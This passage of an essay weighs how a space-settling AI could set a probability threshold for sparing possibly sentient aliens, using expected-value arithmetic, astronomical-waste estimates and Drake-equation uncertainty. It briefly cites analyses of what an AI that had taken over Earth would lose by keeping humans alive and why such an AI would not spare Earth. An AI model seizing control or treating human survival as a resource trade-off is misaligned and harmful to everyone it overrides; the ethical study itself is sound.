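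Credence-weighted rights would give a system with a 15 percent chance of being a person 15 percent of a human's weight. A rescuer would save one human over six such systems, but would save seven systems over one human. Each system might also get 15 percent of a vote. Where a right can't be divided, a lottery might decide who gets it. Schwitzgebel objects that this doesn't escape the dilemma, because the systems are badly oppressed if they are persons, and enough of them will still outweigh real people if they are not.

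This option combines two ideas that lead to different choices for a star system. The first is to multiply the columns' interests by the probability that they have any, which the threshold already does when it compares pH with R. The second is to give them 15 percent of the protection, which is usually a mistake. Columns that receive 15 percent of their light may all die, in which case the AI would have given up that light without protecting any of them. Sparing them all with a 15 percent chance is also worse than simply sparing them. If full sparing means a loss of 100 and H is 1,000, then at a probability of 15 percent the expected loss from using the system is 150, and the lottery's average loss is 142.5.

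Patchy rights would give full protection in some areas and none in others. Schwitzgebel would grant a right where denying it would severely harm the possible person and granting it would pose little risk to humans. Protection from assault and murder meets these conditions better than the right to vote or to reproduce without limit. For the columns, a patchy policy might protect their planet, their light and their freedom from interference, but not a claim to the other five planets. This is the middle of the five treatments, and it seems the best one for a star system as long as the AI knows roughly what the columns need.

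Schwitzgebel thinks that patchy rights may be the best option for AI systems too, but that they would still leave any real persons among them as second-class citizens. I agree, and the same would be true of the columns. Under uncertainty, though, every policy, including full protection, is wrong in some possible cases. The injustice a treatment would involve if the AI knew more should be included in H, but it doesn't by itself rule the treatment out.

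### Very low thresholds

In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, Sebo (2018) compares three principles for how to treat beings that might be sentient. An incautionary principle permits us to treat them as non-sentient, and a precautionary principle requires us to treat them as sentient. Under an expected value principle, we multiply the probability that they are sentient by the moral value they would have if they were. The threshold comes from the expected value principle. Sebo finds the precautionary and expected value principles more plausible than the incautionary one, but thinks either would make morality more demanding than we might have thought.

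This threshold could become extremely demanding for an AI, because almost nothing has a zero chance of being sentient. Sebo, in *Moral Circle Explosion*, gives a low but non-zero probability to plants and to nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons. If the harm in some system would be a trillion times the forgone value, p* is one in a trillion, and the AI must be confident that the chance of sentience is lower than that before it acts on the system, which is hard even for ordinary rocks.

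Danaher discusses this "conscious rocks" objection. If we have to take seriously a tiny chance that rocks are conscious and that we cause them tremendous pain whenever we stand on them, the reasoning seems to have become absurd. Danaher reports the philosopher Dan Moller's reply that we should ignore infinitesimal risks, as we do in other decisions, and Jonathan Matheson's similar reply that we should focus on significant risks.

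Moller (2011), in *Abortion and Moral Risk*, takes a middle position. In one example, Frank, the dean of a medical school, can choose between two research plans. Four of his ten ethics advisers think plan A would be a moral catastrophe, and its only advantage is slightly less paperwork. Moller thinks Frank would be wrong to ignore them, but also that we need not ruin our lives to avoid a remote chance of a trivial wrong. The case of the rocks is harder than either of these, because the chance is remote but the wrong would be enormous.

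A cut-off would exclude the rocks, but it's hard to say where to put it. Danaher points out that some people already consider the chance of a conscious robot vanishingly small, so they could use the cut-off to dismiss the cases in dispute.

Any cut-off also depends on how the AI describes the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that one outcome, such as ten years of happy life, can be split into many slightly different versions, each too improbable to count. An AI that gave the columns a 1 percent chance of having minds could likewise divide that chance among ten thousand equally likely kinds of mind, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and ignore them all.

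*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2020) argues that a rule for ignoring small risks will either tell people to ignore risks they shouldn't, including a person's certain death, or be unusable by ordinary people with limited information. The rule must also apply either locally, to each risk separately, or globally, to their total. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022) discusses their argument that both choices lead to problems. If a million star systems each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing moral patients, an AI that applies the rule locally and uses every system has a 63 percent chance of using at least one that is inhabited. If the rule applies globally, the AI may ignore risks only when their total is tiny, so it can ignore almost none of them.

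Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem goes beyond cut-offs. In their opening example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks like a good deal. After 50,000 of them, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

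We must either accept such long shots, or at some point refuse an arbitrarily large gain because it is slightly less likely, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call the first option reckless and the second timid, and the same choice arises for harms. The formula R/H is reckless if H has no upper limit, because a large enough harm will outweigh any planet, however unlikely the harm is.

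The natural way to avoid this is to set an upper limit on how bad outcomes can be, so that beyond some point extra suffering hardly adds to H. Beckstead and Thomas are especially skeptical of such a limit for harms, since additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad. A limit would also, strangely, make the badness of torturing the columns depend on distant events. If terrible things had already happened in remote galaxies, the total might be so close to the limit that torturing the columns would make almost no difference, and that seems worse than giving a few rocks too much consideration.

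None of this shows that an AI has to spare every rock. Moller says we should judge an act by its net risk, which is the moral risk of acting minus that of not acting. Danaher likewise answers the rocks objection by weighing what could be lost on both sides. The chance that rocks feel anything may be so small, and the benefits of using them so large, that we should keep using them as we do now. For an AI that could use the rocks, R may be enormous too.

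Remote possibilities can also add to the expected benefit of using a system. Suppose the AI assigns a one-in-a-trillion chance that a planet's rocks contain minds, which would suffer 10^15 units of harm if the AI used the planet. The expected harm is 1,000 units, so if R is 1, the AI should spare the rocks. But suppose there is also a one-in-a-trillion chance that the planet's material would save a project worth 10^15 units from failing. Including that chance raises R to 1,001, so the AI should use the planet. A policy will spare too much if it counts remote possibilities only as harms, or too little if it counts them only as benefits.

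Arguments for protecting the long-term future face the same difficulty. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should take priority over everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion. But Kokotajlo finds it hard to reject the usual long-term projects for their low chance of success without also rejecting seat belts and voting.

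Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" response to offers of a tiny chance at a huge reward. They model it on a familiar objection to Pascal's wager, that a different god might reward people for not believing. A similar argument could apply to rocks, which might suffer when the AI breaks them up, but might also be suffering now and be better off broken up. With no evidence either way, these possibilities roughly cancel out. The columns are different because their behavior might give the AI some evidence about what is good or bad for them.

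Before launch, the makers could check the threshold by applying the policy to familiar things. If the policy tells the AI to spare a lump of granite even when that means giving up a great deal, the threshold is probably below the smallest probability that the AI ever assigns to anything, and the AI will find possible moral patients around every star. If the policy readily lets the AI use a planet full of octopuses, the threshold may be above any probability that the AI would give to a mind unlike a human one. A policy that never spares anything can be correct if R is greater than H everywhere, but the makers should recheck both figures before accepting that result.

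## Estimating what a false positive costs

The forgone value, R, depends on how much value the AI could get from a star, how much of the star it must give up to spare the mineral columns, and for how long. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* is the usual starting point for estimating the value of a star.

### From a supercluster to a single star

Bostrom's calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. One version assumes that settlers run simulated human minds on computers powered by stars, while the other assumes only biological people.

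| | Simulated minds | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Computing power from one star | 10^42 operations per second | – |
| Computing power for one human mind | 10^17 operations per second | – |
| Lives one star supports at a time | 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^25 | 10^10 (assumed) |
| Lives the supercluster supports at a time | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 3 × 10^28 | about 3 × 10^13 |

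The last row assumes each life lasts a century. Bostrom rounds the first figure to 10^29 and gives the second as more than ten trillion. He also mentions a much larger estimate of at least 10^46 lives per century, which assumes settlers could use all the usable energy that now dissipates. No known technology comes close to that.

For a single flagged system, only the fourth row matters. A star could support about 10^25 simulated minds or 10^10 biological people at any one time, regardless of how many stars the supercluster has.

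The choice between these two figures changes the result by a factor of 10^15, far more than anything else in the calculation. An AI that doubts whether the columns are sentient should also ask whether the minds it plans to simulate would be. But with figures this large, that doubt makes little difference. If the AI gives simulated minds only a 1 percent chance of being moral patients, the star would still support 10^23 moral patients in expectation, ten trillion times the biological figure.

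The computing power of a brain is uncertain too. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating it. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not to be enough, finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. With Bostrom's figure for the star, there could be 10^27 minds if each needed 10^15 operations per second, and 10^21 minds if each needed 10^21 operations per second. These estimates are for performing tasks as well as a brain does, and a computer that did so might still have no experiences.

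Bostrom's figure for the star assumes advanced nanotechnology and a computer the size of a planet. *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System* instead assumes a shell that captures all the Sun's light and runs an ideal computer at the temperature of empty space, which gives 1.47 × 10^49 bits per second. That is about ten million times Bostrom's figure, although the two are not quite comparable because one arithmetic operation can involve many bits.

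These figures count the lives a star supports at one time. The Sun should shine for roughly another five billion years, or 50 million centuries. Over that period, a star like it could support about 5 × 10^17 biological lives or 5 × 10^32 simulated ones, each a century long. The makers have to measure R and H over the same period. If they compare a century of forgone lives with all the harm that using the planet will ever cause, they will underestimate R by a factor of 50 million.

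R also depends on what the AI would otherwise have done with the star. Bostrom assumes the lives would be worth living. If the AI would have used the star to power a store of unneeded spare parts, sparing it loses almost nothing of value. Moral views also differ on whether lives that never begin are a loss at all, and on whether the billionth star adds as much as the first.

### How much of the star the AI gives up

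A planet blocks a disc of light, while its star shines in every direction. To find the planet's share, divide the area of that disc by the area of a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

Earth has a radius r of 6.4 million meters and orbits at a distance d of 150 billion meters, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives consistent figures of 2 × 10^17 watts intercepted by Earth and 4 × 10^26 watts emitted by the Sun.

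If the planet with the columns is like Earth in size and distance from its star, leaving it the light it receives means giving up enough power for 4.5 × 10^15 simulated minds. That is far fewer than the 10^25 lost by giving up the whole star, but still more than half a million times the present population of Earth.

Giving up even a small share is still a loss. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares expecting a superintelligent AI to leave us alone because the Solar System is so large to expecting Bernard Arnault to hand over $77 because he has $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would need a reason to want to. Likewise, an AI that cared nothing for the columns would close the gap in its shell and take the extra light. An AI that does care about possible moral patients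 would give up little by acting on that concern, because the share is small.

The AI may, however, be short of material rather than light. Bostrom's 10^42 operations per second require a computer the size of a planet. The AI can get the material for it from one of the five other planets around the same star. If the columns' planet were the only one, sparing it might mean losing a large part of the system's value, even though it catches almost none of the light.

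The biological figure of ten billion people per star is roughly one well-filled planet, since Earth already supports about eight billion on its tiny share of sunlight. If settlers need a habitable planet and the system has only one, sparing it means losing nearly all of the 10^10 lives. If they can live in artificial habitats, they can easily spare the planet, but then ten billion is probably far too low for a whole star. The makers therefore shouldn't multiply the biological figure by the planet's share of light, which would value a habitable world at about four and a half people.

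Sparing a planet can also slow the AI down. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers what an AI that had taken over would lose by keeping humans alive, and concludes that the main loss would probably come from slower industrial expansion. The delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year, so the AI would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could use in the long run. This estimate is for Earth, where a delay would hold up all later expansion. Sparing a planet around a distant star would mostly delay work in that system.

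The makers can check for one common mistake by changing the size of what the AI is trying to protect. If the policy estimates that sparing columns that cover a whole planet would use up the same resources as sparing columns that fill one crater, it is counting the entire star as lost in both cases. The AI may then destroy the columns to save resources it never had to give up.

### Delay and permanent loss

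Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^29 lives, but he concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Existential risks are those that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what settlers could achieve, while failing to settle space at all loses all of it. If settlers would use the stars for at least a billion years, raising the chance that they get there by one percentage point is worth at least ten million years of that use. Bostrom therefore claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

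The same reasoning applies to one star. If the AI would use the star at a steady rate, the share of its value lost to a delay is:

length of delay / time the star would have been in use

Suppose the AI leaves the whole system alone for a thousand years while it studies the columns. If the star has five billion years left, the AI loses one five-millionth of the star's remaining light. In the earlier example, giving up the system meant a loss of 100 units, and a study was worth doing if the delay lost less than 72. A thousand-year delay would lose 0.00002 units.

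Sparing only the planet can give up less starlight than pausing all construction. Leaving the planet its light for the next five billion years gives up as much as leaving the whole star unused for a little over two years. So if the AI is confident that the rest of the system is empty and that construction will not disturb the columns, it can start building elsewhere while it studies them. Otherwise, even a long pause loses very little compared with giving up the system.

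The expansion of the universe makes some delays more harmful. Distant galaxies are moving away faster and faster, and nothing sent from here can ever reach those beyond a certain distance. Ord calls the region within this limit the affectable universe. It extends 16.5 billion light-years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, with 10^21 to 10^23 stars. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond this limit.

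About three galaxies slip out of reach every year. That is an enormous loss in absolute terms, but only about one part in five billion of the affectable universe. Ord gives the losses for longer delays:

| Delay before setting out | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
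| 10 billion years | about 80% |

Ord argues that a year's delay would be worth it if it improved what a civilization did in each galaxy by even one part in five billion. This is a strong reason for the makers to work on the attribution policy before launch, because a better policy would improve the results everywhere. It does not show that delaying the entire expansion to study one planet would be worthwhile, because the delay would affect billions of galaxies and most of the benefit would go to one system.

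Normally, though, the AI can study one planet without delaying anything else. The galaxies of our Local Group, including the Milky Way and Andromeda, are bound together by gravity and will not drift out of reach. By pausing at a star in the Milky Way, the AI therefore forgoes only what that star would have provided in the meantime, unless it needs the star as a stepping stone to other galaxies. Even then, it could probably use a neighboring star.

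These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Ord warns that this isn't settled. If the acceleration stopped, the limit on reachable galaxies could disappear and delay would matter less. If dark energy grew stronger, expansion could eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, leaving much less time to use any resources.

The light lost during a delay may not matter much either. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light. Dropping matter into black holes could in principle convert 5.7 percent of its mass into light, so an AI that mastered this would still have nearly all of a star's usable energy after waiting a very long time. Waiting might even help, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years, the same energy might support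 a trillion times as much computation. Ord treats this as an upper limit, because it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures, and other researchers have questioned the strategy. If it does work, an AI would lose very little by postponing its use of a star, but far more than Bostrom's figures suggest by giving the star up forever.

The greater danger is that a delay never ends, because an AI that waits until it is sure about the columns may never be sure. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that its study will settle nothing and that the AI will then leave the system alone for good. The expected loss from this possibility is 0.1R, compared with 0.0000002R for a thousand years of waiting. The makers should therefore decide in advance how long a study may last and what the AI should do if the study settles nothing.

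They can test whether the policy treats delay as loss by shortening the study. If the estimate assigns the same loss to a ten-year study as to a permanent ban on using the planet, something is wrong, and the AI will tend to use a system that it could have studied first with almost no loss.

### How many systems the AI would flag

The total cost also depends on how many systems the AI flags. For a galaxy of 300 billion stars, which is Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's figure for the Milky Way in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), the losses would be as follows if every flag led to permanent sparing:

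| Share of systems flagged | Light lost by sparing whole systems | Light lost by sparing one Earth-like planet in each |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 300,000 stars | 0.00014 of a star |
| One in a thousand | 300 million stars | 0.14 of a star |
| One in ten | 30 billion stars | about 13 stars |

If the AI flags one system in ten and spares each one whole, it gives up a tenth of the galaxy, enough for 3 × 10^35 simulated minds at a time. But if it can protect the possible inhabitants by sparing only a planet and the light that reaches it, it could flag a tenth of all systems and still lose far less than it would by sparing one whole system in a million. Planets that orbit close to small, dim stars catch a larger share of their star's light. An Earth-sized planet ten times closer to its star than Earth is to the Sun catches a hundred times Earth's share, but that is still only about one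 part in 22 million.

Nobody knows which row is realistic, partly because nobody knows how common life is. The Drake equation estimates how many detectable civilizations the galaxy has by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the lifetime of a civilization. People usually put in one best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show how misleading this can be. They multiply nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for all nine gives one civilization per billion stars, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have about 100 civilizations and almost no chance of being empty. But if the calculation includes the full range for every factor, the galaxy is empty more than 21 percent of the time.

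With more realistic ranges, the mean number of civilizations in the Milky Way was 27 million, while the median was only 0.32. The mean corresponds to about one civilization per 11,000 stars and the median to less than one per 900 billion. They differ so much because the origin of life might be easy or almost impossibly hard. The cost of sparing grows with the number of systems, so a small chance of a crowded galaxy can account for most of the expected cost, which makes the median a poor guide to it.

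Sandberg and colleagues also account for the fact that nobody has seen another civilization. They then put the chance that we are alone at between 53 and 99.6 percent for the galaxy, and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe. The highest figures come from the absence of any sign that someone has settled our part of the galaxy, which also reduces the mean number of civilizations to 0.072.

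Simple life could still be common. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire, 2025) compares the time life typically takes to begin with the time a planet stays habitable. The first depends on chemistry and the second mainly on the star, so it would be a coincidence if they were similar. The first should therefore be either much shorter or much longer than the second. Whitmire treats life's presence on Earth as evidence that it is much shorter, and gives this a probability above 0.91, assuming both possibilities were equally likely beforehand.

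The standard objection, from the physicist Brandon Carter, is that we could only find ourselves on a planet where life had begun, so finding it here is no evidence of how easily it begins. Whitmire replies that we should assess the evidence as if we did not already know about it, and *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) continues the dispute. A single example, without which we would not be here to observe it, seems a weak basis for a figure as high as 0.91.

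Many scientists still think there is life elsewhere. In *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues found that 86.6 percent of the astrobiologists who responded agreed that at least basic life probably exists elsewhere, while 67.4 percent agreed for complex life and 58.2 percent for intelligent life. But the statements were about life "somewhere in the universe", and one inhabited planet in a distant galaxy would make them true. We can therefore infer little from the answers about whether the AI would find life around one star in ten or one in a trillion.

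Telescopes could narrow the range somewhat. *What if we find nothing?* (2025) simulates surveys of up to 100 planets that find no life, to estimate how tightly such a result would limit the share of planets that have it. As a rough illustration, if one planet in ten had life and astronomers could always detect it, the chance of finding none on 100 planets would be about 1 in 38,000. Finding none would therefore let them confidently reject that share. But they would almost certainly find none if one planet in a million had life, so they could not distinguish that share from zero.

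Even a reliable figure for life would not be the one the AI needs, because the AI might also flag crystals and odd chemistry, and it might pass over most life. In 2025 scientists announced possible signs of life on the distant planet K2-18b and possible signs of ancient life in a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls. *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, by Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, found that only 6.6 percent of astrobiologists thought scientists had probably found life on K2-18b, and 15.1 percent thought so about the rock. Another 28 percent were neutral about K2-18b, and 40.3 percent were neutral about the rock.

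A rule that flagged every possible sign of life would include both. But the possible life on Mars would be ancient and probably microbial, so even a confirmed discovery would give the AI little reason to spare the planet for its inhabitants' sake. Two such cases among the few places scientists have studied closely suggest that ambiguous signs could be fairly common. But scientists chose those places because they looked promising, so the AI might flag a much smaller share of the systems it passes.

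The AI will have a better way to estimate the share, because it can count how many of the first thousand systems it flags. Its makers can't do this before launch, but they can tell it in advance how to respond if flags are a thousand times more common than they expected.

### If someone else would take the star

So far, R has been calculated as if a star the AI spares will go unused. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) discusses whether other civilizations will eventually claim most of the resources we could have used. It quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks one could reasonably put a 90 percent chance on aliens settling the systems we would otherwise settle, and believe that their civilization would have similar value to ours. Ord replies that we are more likely to be alone in the affectable universe.

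If MacAskill's example is right, what the AI loses by sparing a star is the difference between what it would have done there and what the others will do. Let q be the chance that another civilization takes the star, and v the value it would create there as a fraction of what the AI would have created. Ignoring any difference in timing, the loss becomes:

R × (1 − qv)

If q is 0.9 and v is 1, the loss falls to a tenth of R. If the other civilization would create nothing of value, v is 0 and the loss is still R. If it would fill the system with suffering, v is negative and the loss is greater than R. Aliens might be more or less compassionate than we are, and nobody has much evidence either way.

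This possibility doesn't straightforwardly favor sparing the planet, because the next civilization to arrive might take it apart. The AI would then have given up the planet without protecting the columns for long. To protect them, it would have to leave a guard, whose cost belongs in R.

### False positives that expand

The columns don't move, so if they are only minerals, sparing them means giving up at most their own star system. Sparing a false positive that builds spacecraft could mean giving up much more, because it could spread to other systems.

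The AI might instead find a civilization of machines that mine asteroids, repair one another and launch probes, but feel nothing and do not matter morally in any other way. If it wrongly treats them as moral patients, it will leave them to do as they please. If their probes spread at 1 percent of the speed of light, the probes will be 100 light-years away after 10,000 years. A sphere of that radius around the Sun contains more than ten thousand stars. The probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. Sandberg and colleagues report that most published estimates of the time needed to settle a galaxy are similar.

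Delay therefore loses much more value here. Studying the columns for 10,000 years loses two-millionths of the value of one star. If the AI studies the machines for as long without restraining them, it could lose thousands of stars that would have supported good lives. Even a small chance of expansion can account for most of the expected loss. A one-in-a-million chance that the machines would eventually take every star in the Milky Way adds an expected loss of 300,000 stars, compared with one star for the system they live in.

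Instead of destroying the machines or letting them take the galaxy, the AI could leave them their own system and stop them from claiming others. This would limit the loss to one star plus the resources used to contain them. If the machines turn out to be moral patients, confining them wrongs them, and H should include that wrong. But confinement may be much less serious than destruction, and unlike destruction, it can end when the AI learns more.

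If an AI spares something capable of leaving its star system, it should keep guards in that system to contain it. Ord explains that if a civilization expands at half the speed of light, it has already come halfway to a distant observer by the time the observer can see that it has set out. A watch post 1,000 light-years away would detect the departure when the first probes were 500 light-years from home.

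## Estimating the cost of destroying or displacing beings who matter

To compare the harm, H, with the forgone value, R, the AI has to measure both in the same unit. The estimates of R counted lives that each last a century and are worth living, so H can count them too. If the AI uses a planet where moral patients live:

H = N × w × T + S + F

N is the number of inhabitants. T is the number of centuries each would still have lived, and w is how good that time would have been, on a scale where a good human life is 1. S is the suffering the AI causes while removing them, and F is the value of the lives their descendants would have led.

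If the AI displaces the inhabitants without killing them, w is how much worse their lives become. Inhabitants who end up half as well off on a poorer planet lose half as much as they would by dying. S depends on the method. An AI that cut off a planet's sunlight would freeze and starve everyone on it, which is much worse for them than a death they never noticed.

If a population would have lasted a long time, F is by far the largest part of the loss. Ten billion natives, each with 50 years left to live, would themselves lose the equivalent of 5 × 10^9 lives. If their descendants would have kept the population at ten billion until the star burned out in five billion years, F is 5 × 10^17 lives, a hundred million times the natives' own loss.

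Leaving descendants out of H is therefore a serious mistake when R includes every settler who would live around the star over those five billion years. With ten billion settlers at a time, R is also 5 × 10^17, so the threshold p* = R/H should be about 1. Omitting F raises it to 100 million.

We can measure R and H over the same period without assuming that the natives would survive to the end of it. Earth has only one or two billion habitable years left, according to Riché's *Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources* (2025), and a civilization might destroy itself much sooner. If the natives would last only another million years on average, F falls to 10^14. But an AI that spared them could also shade their planet as its star brightened, or help them through a disaster, so how long they survive depends partly on what the AI does afterward.

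### Microbes, insects and persons

The value of the inhabitants alive at any one time varies enormously with what they are:

| World | Inhabitants | Value of each, compared with a human | Total, in human equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes that feel nothing | Any number | 0 | 0 |
| Insects in Earth's numbers | 10^19 | One-millionth (assumed) | 10^13 |
| A civilization of persons | 10^10 | 1 | 10^10 |
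| Persons with a thousand times our welfare | 10^10 | 1,000 | 10^13 |

Counting microbes as zero assumes that only experience matters for its own sake, a view Baum (2016) defends in *The Ethics of Outer Space*. Baum contrasts it with an ecocentric view, which values flourishing ecosystems and so gives microbes some weight. The ecocentric view doesn't necessarily protect them, because an ecocentrist who adds up consequences would let settlers harm native life if the result was more flourishing overall. Settlers bring ecosystems with them, and even one human body contains a diverse community of microbes.

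Microbes can also have descendants who matter. Suppose a microbial world has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a civilization of ten billion that lasts a billion years. F is then 10^11 lives in expectation, twenty times what ten billion living natives would lose by dying now. An AI that counted descendants only for the microbes would wrongly protect their planet over the natives' planet.

The figures for insects come from Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's example. The number of animals is the more certain part of that estimate. The Weizmann Institute estimates that 10^19 arthropods, including mites and spiders as well as insects, live underground. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all land arthropods have a dry mass of about 300 million tons, similar to that of humanity and its livestock, though they are less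 sure about those above ground.

The value of each animal is much harder to estimate, because nobody has measured an insect's capacity for pleasure and pain, let alone an alien's. If an insect's capacity were a billionth of a human's instead of a millionth, the insect world would count for exactly as much as the civilization.

Even the sign of w can be uncertain. Knutsson (2019) reports two specialists' ratings of the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. For chickens raised for meat, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave 3 and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields gave −8. Knutsson thinks that wild animals generally fare badly too, partly because many species produce large numbers of young, most of which die early.

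If the lives on a planet were bad on balance, H would be negative on the total view, and the AI would have a reason to destroy the planet even if it had no use for the planet itself. If good and bad lives seemed equally likely, the two possibilities could cancel out and leave H near zero, however sure the AI was that the animals could feel. An AI in that position knows too little to treat H as zero. It could study the animals further, and if their lives turned out to be bad, it might be able to improve them.

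Persons also seem to lose something by dying that insects do not. McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that the strength of an individual's interest in a future good depends on how good it would be and on how closely the individual is connected to its future self through things such as memories, plans and character. An adult human has many such connections, while a newborn has very few. On this account, a painless death does little harm to an insect, so the table exaggerates what the insects would lose by dying, though not how much they would suffer if they starved.

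### Beings with greater claims than ours

Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* distinguishes two ways a being could have a stronger claim than a human. A super-beneficiary is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". A super-patient has superhuman moral status, so its pain or pleasure counts for more than the same pain or pleasure in a human. Shulman and Bostrom prefer these terms to the older "utility monster", which they find pejorative.

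Super-beneficiaries raise w. If the natives got more value from their sunlight than anyone the AI could put in their place, then on a total view the AI should leave it to them, and perhaps give them the rest of the star too. Baum extends this reasoning to humans. If we met aliens capable of much better experiences, humanity might have to destroy itself to make room for them. Baum admits this may sound absurd but sees it as a case of sacrifice for the greater good.

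For super-patients, w must be multiplied by an extra weight, and it's hard to say what could justify one. Ćirković and Katić (2022), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, base superior moral status on advanced moral reasoning and consistently acting on it. They think such beings probably exist, because most Earth-like planets are much older than Earth (by about two billion years at the median), and any civilization that survived that long must have been good at avoiding catastrophe.

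Survival is weak evidence of moral wisdom, though, since a civilization could also last by crushing all dissent. It also isn't clear that better conduct makes a being matter more, since a saint's toothache doesn't seem worse than a thief's. Ćirković and Katić also claim that such beings could teach us something about morality, which gives the AI a more practical reason to spare them. The AI might learn from them that its attribution policy was wrong before applying it to the next thousand systems.

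### The future a civilization might have had

Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste applies to anyone who could settle space. If the AI destroys a young civilization, the loss may include all the stars that the civilization would eventually have filled with good lives. The obvious reply is that the AI will fill those stars instead.

Both points fit into one formula. Suppose the natives would have settled n other stars, and take the value the AI would create around one star as the unit. Let v be the value the natives would create around each star, and s the value that someone else, including the AI, would create there if the natives were gone. The natives' expansion then adds to F:

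n × (v − s)

Suppose the natives would have settled 1,000 stars and used them just as well as the AI would, so v is 1. If nobody else would ever use those stars, s is 0 and the loss is 1,000 stars' worth of value. If the AI would take them all, s is 1 and the loss is zero.

Some researchers have estimated how much of humanity's share of space other civilizations would take if humanity never left Earth. Riché's best guess is 84 percent, and his more conservative figure is 64 percent. With v still 1, the loss from the 1,000 stars would be 160 stars under the first estimate and 360 under the second. Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) estimates that others will already hold 95 percent of the reachable universe when our descendants arrive. If we didn't take the remaining 5 percent, others would eventually take about 70 percent of it and the rest would stay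 empty.

These figures depend on disputed assumptions. Riché's are based on the assumption that we should choose as if we were also choosing for exact copies of ourselves elsewhere in the universe, which gives more weight to possible universes with many civilizations. For people who count only what they themselves cause, Riché finds the idea of a crowded universe mostly incorrect. The AI's case is simpler in one respect, because the AI is expanding anyway and would take most of the natives' stars itself, bringing the share of stars left unused close to zero.

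The AI fully replaces the natives only if it would also make as good use of the stars as they would have. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, suggest that if humanity died out, whoever settled space instead might do worse in expectation. One of their reasons, which *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes, is that human descendants are more likely to share our considered preferences. But alien philosophers could say the same about their own descendants, so an impartial judge couldn't use this reason to decide which civilization would do better.

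Nobody can estimate alien values to one part in a million, yet a difference that small between v and s is enough to decide whether the natives' expansion would be a gain or a loss. If v were larger than s by that amount, losing the natives' 1,000 stars would waste a thousandth of a star's value, which is about two million times the value of the sunlight that falls on their planet. If v were smaller by the same amount, their expansion would be a loss.

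The AI could confine the natives to their own system without first settling whether v exceeds s, and let them expand later if they turned out to use stars better than it does. Killing them removes that option, so the chance that v exceeds s is a reason to spare them even on the total view. This reason is weaker if the AI could learn to do whatever the natives do well.

If the AI destroyed a civilization, taking over the stars would also not make up for the loss of the influence that civilization could have had on later cultures. In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson expects expanding civilizations to fill the universe within about a billion years. Each could then influence the mix of cultures that follows.

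### Thresholds for ten billion natives

Now suppose that ten billion natives, each of whom matters as much as a human, would stay on their planet for as long as the star lasts. At any one time H is then 10^10 lives, leaving out the suffering of being removed. Combining this population with Bostrom's figures for a star and an Earth-like planet's share of its light gives four thresholds, which neither Bostrom nor Ord calculates:

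| Who would replace the natives | What the AI gives up by sparing them | R, in lives at a time | p* = R/H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological settlers | The whole star | 10^10 | 1 |
| Biological settlers | The planet's light | 4.5 | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| Simulated minds | The whole star | 10^25 | 10^15 |
| Simulated minds | The planet's light | 4.5 × 10^15 | 4.5 × 10^5 |

In the first row, the AI would replace ten billion natives with ten billion other people. Sparing the natives is no better than replacing them even if they are certainly moral patients, and it is worse if there is any doubt that they are.

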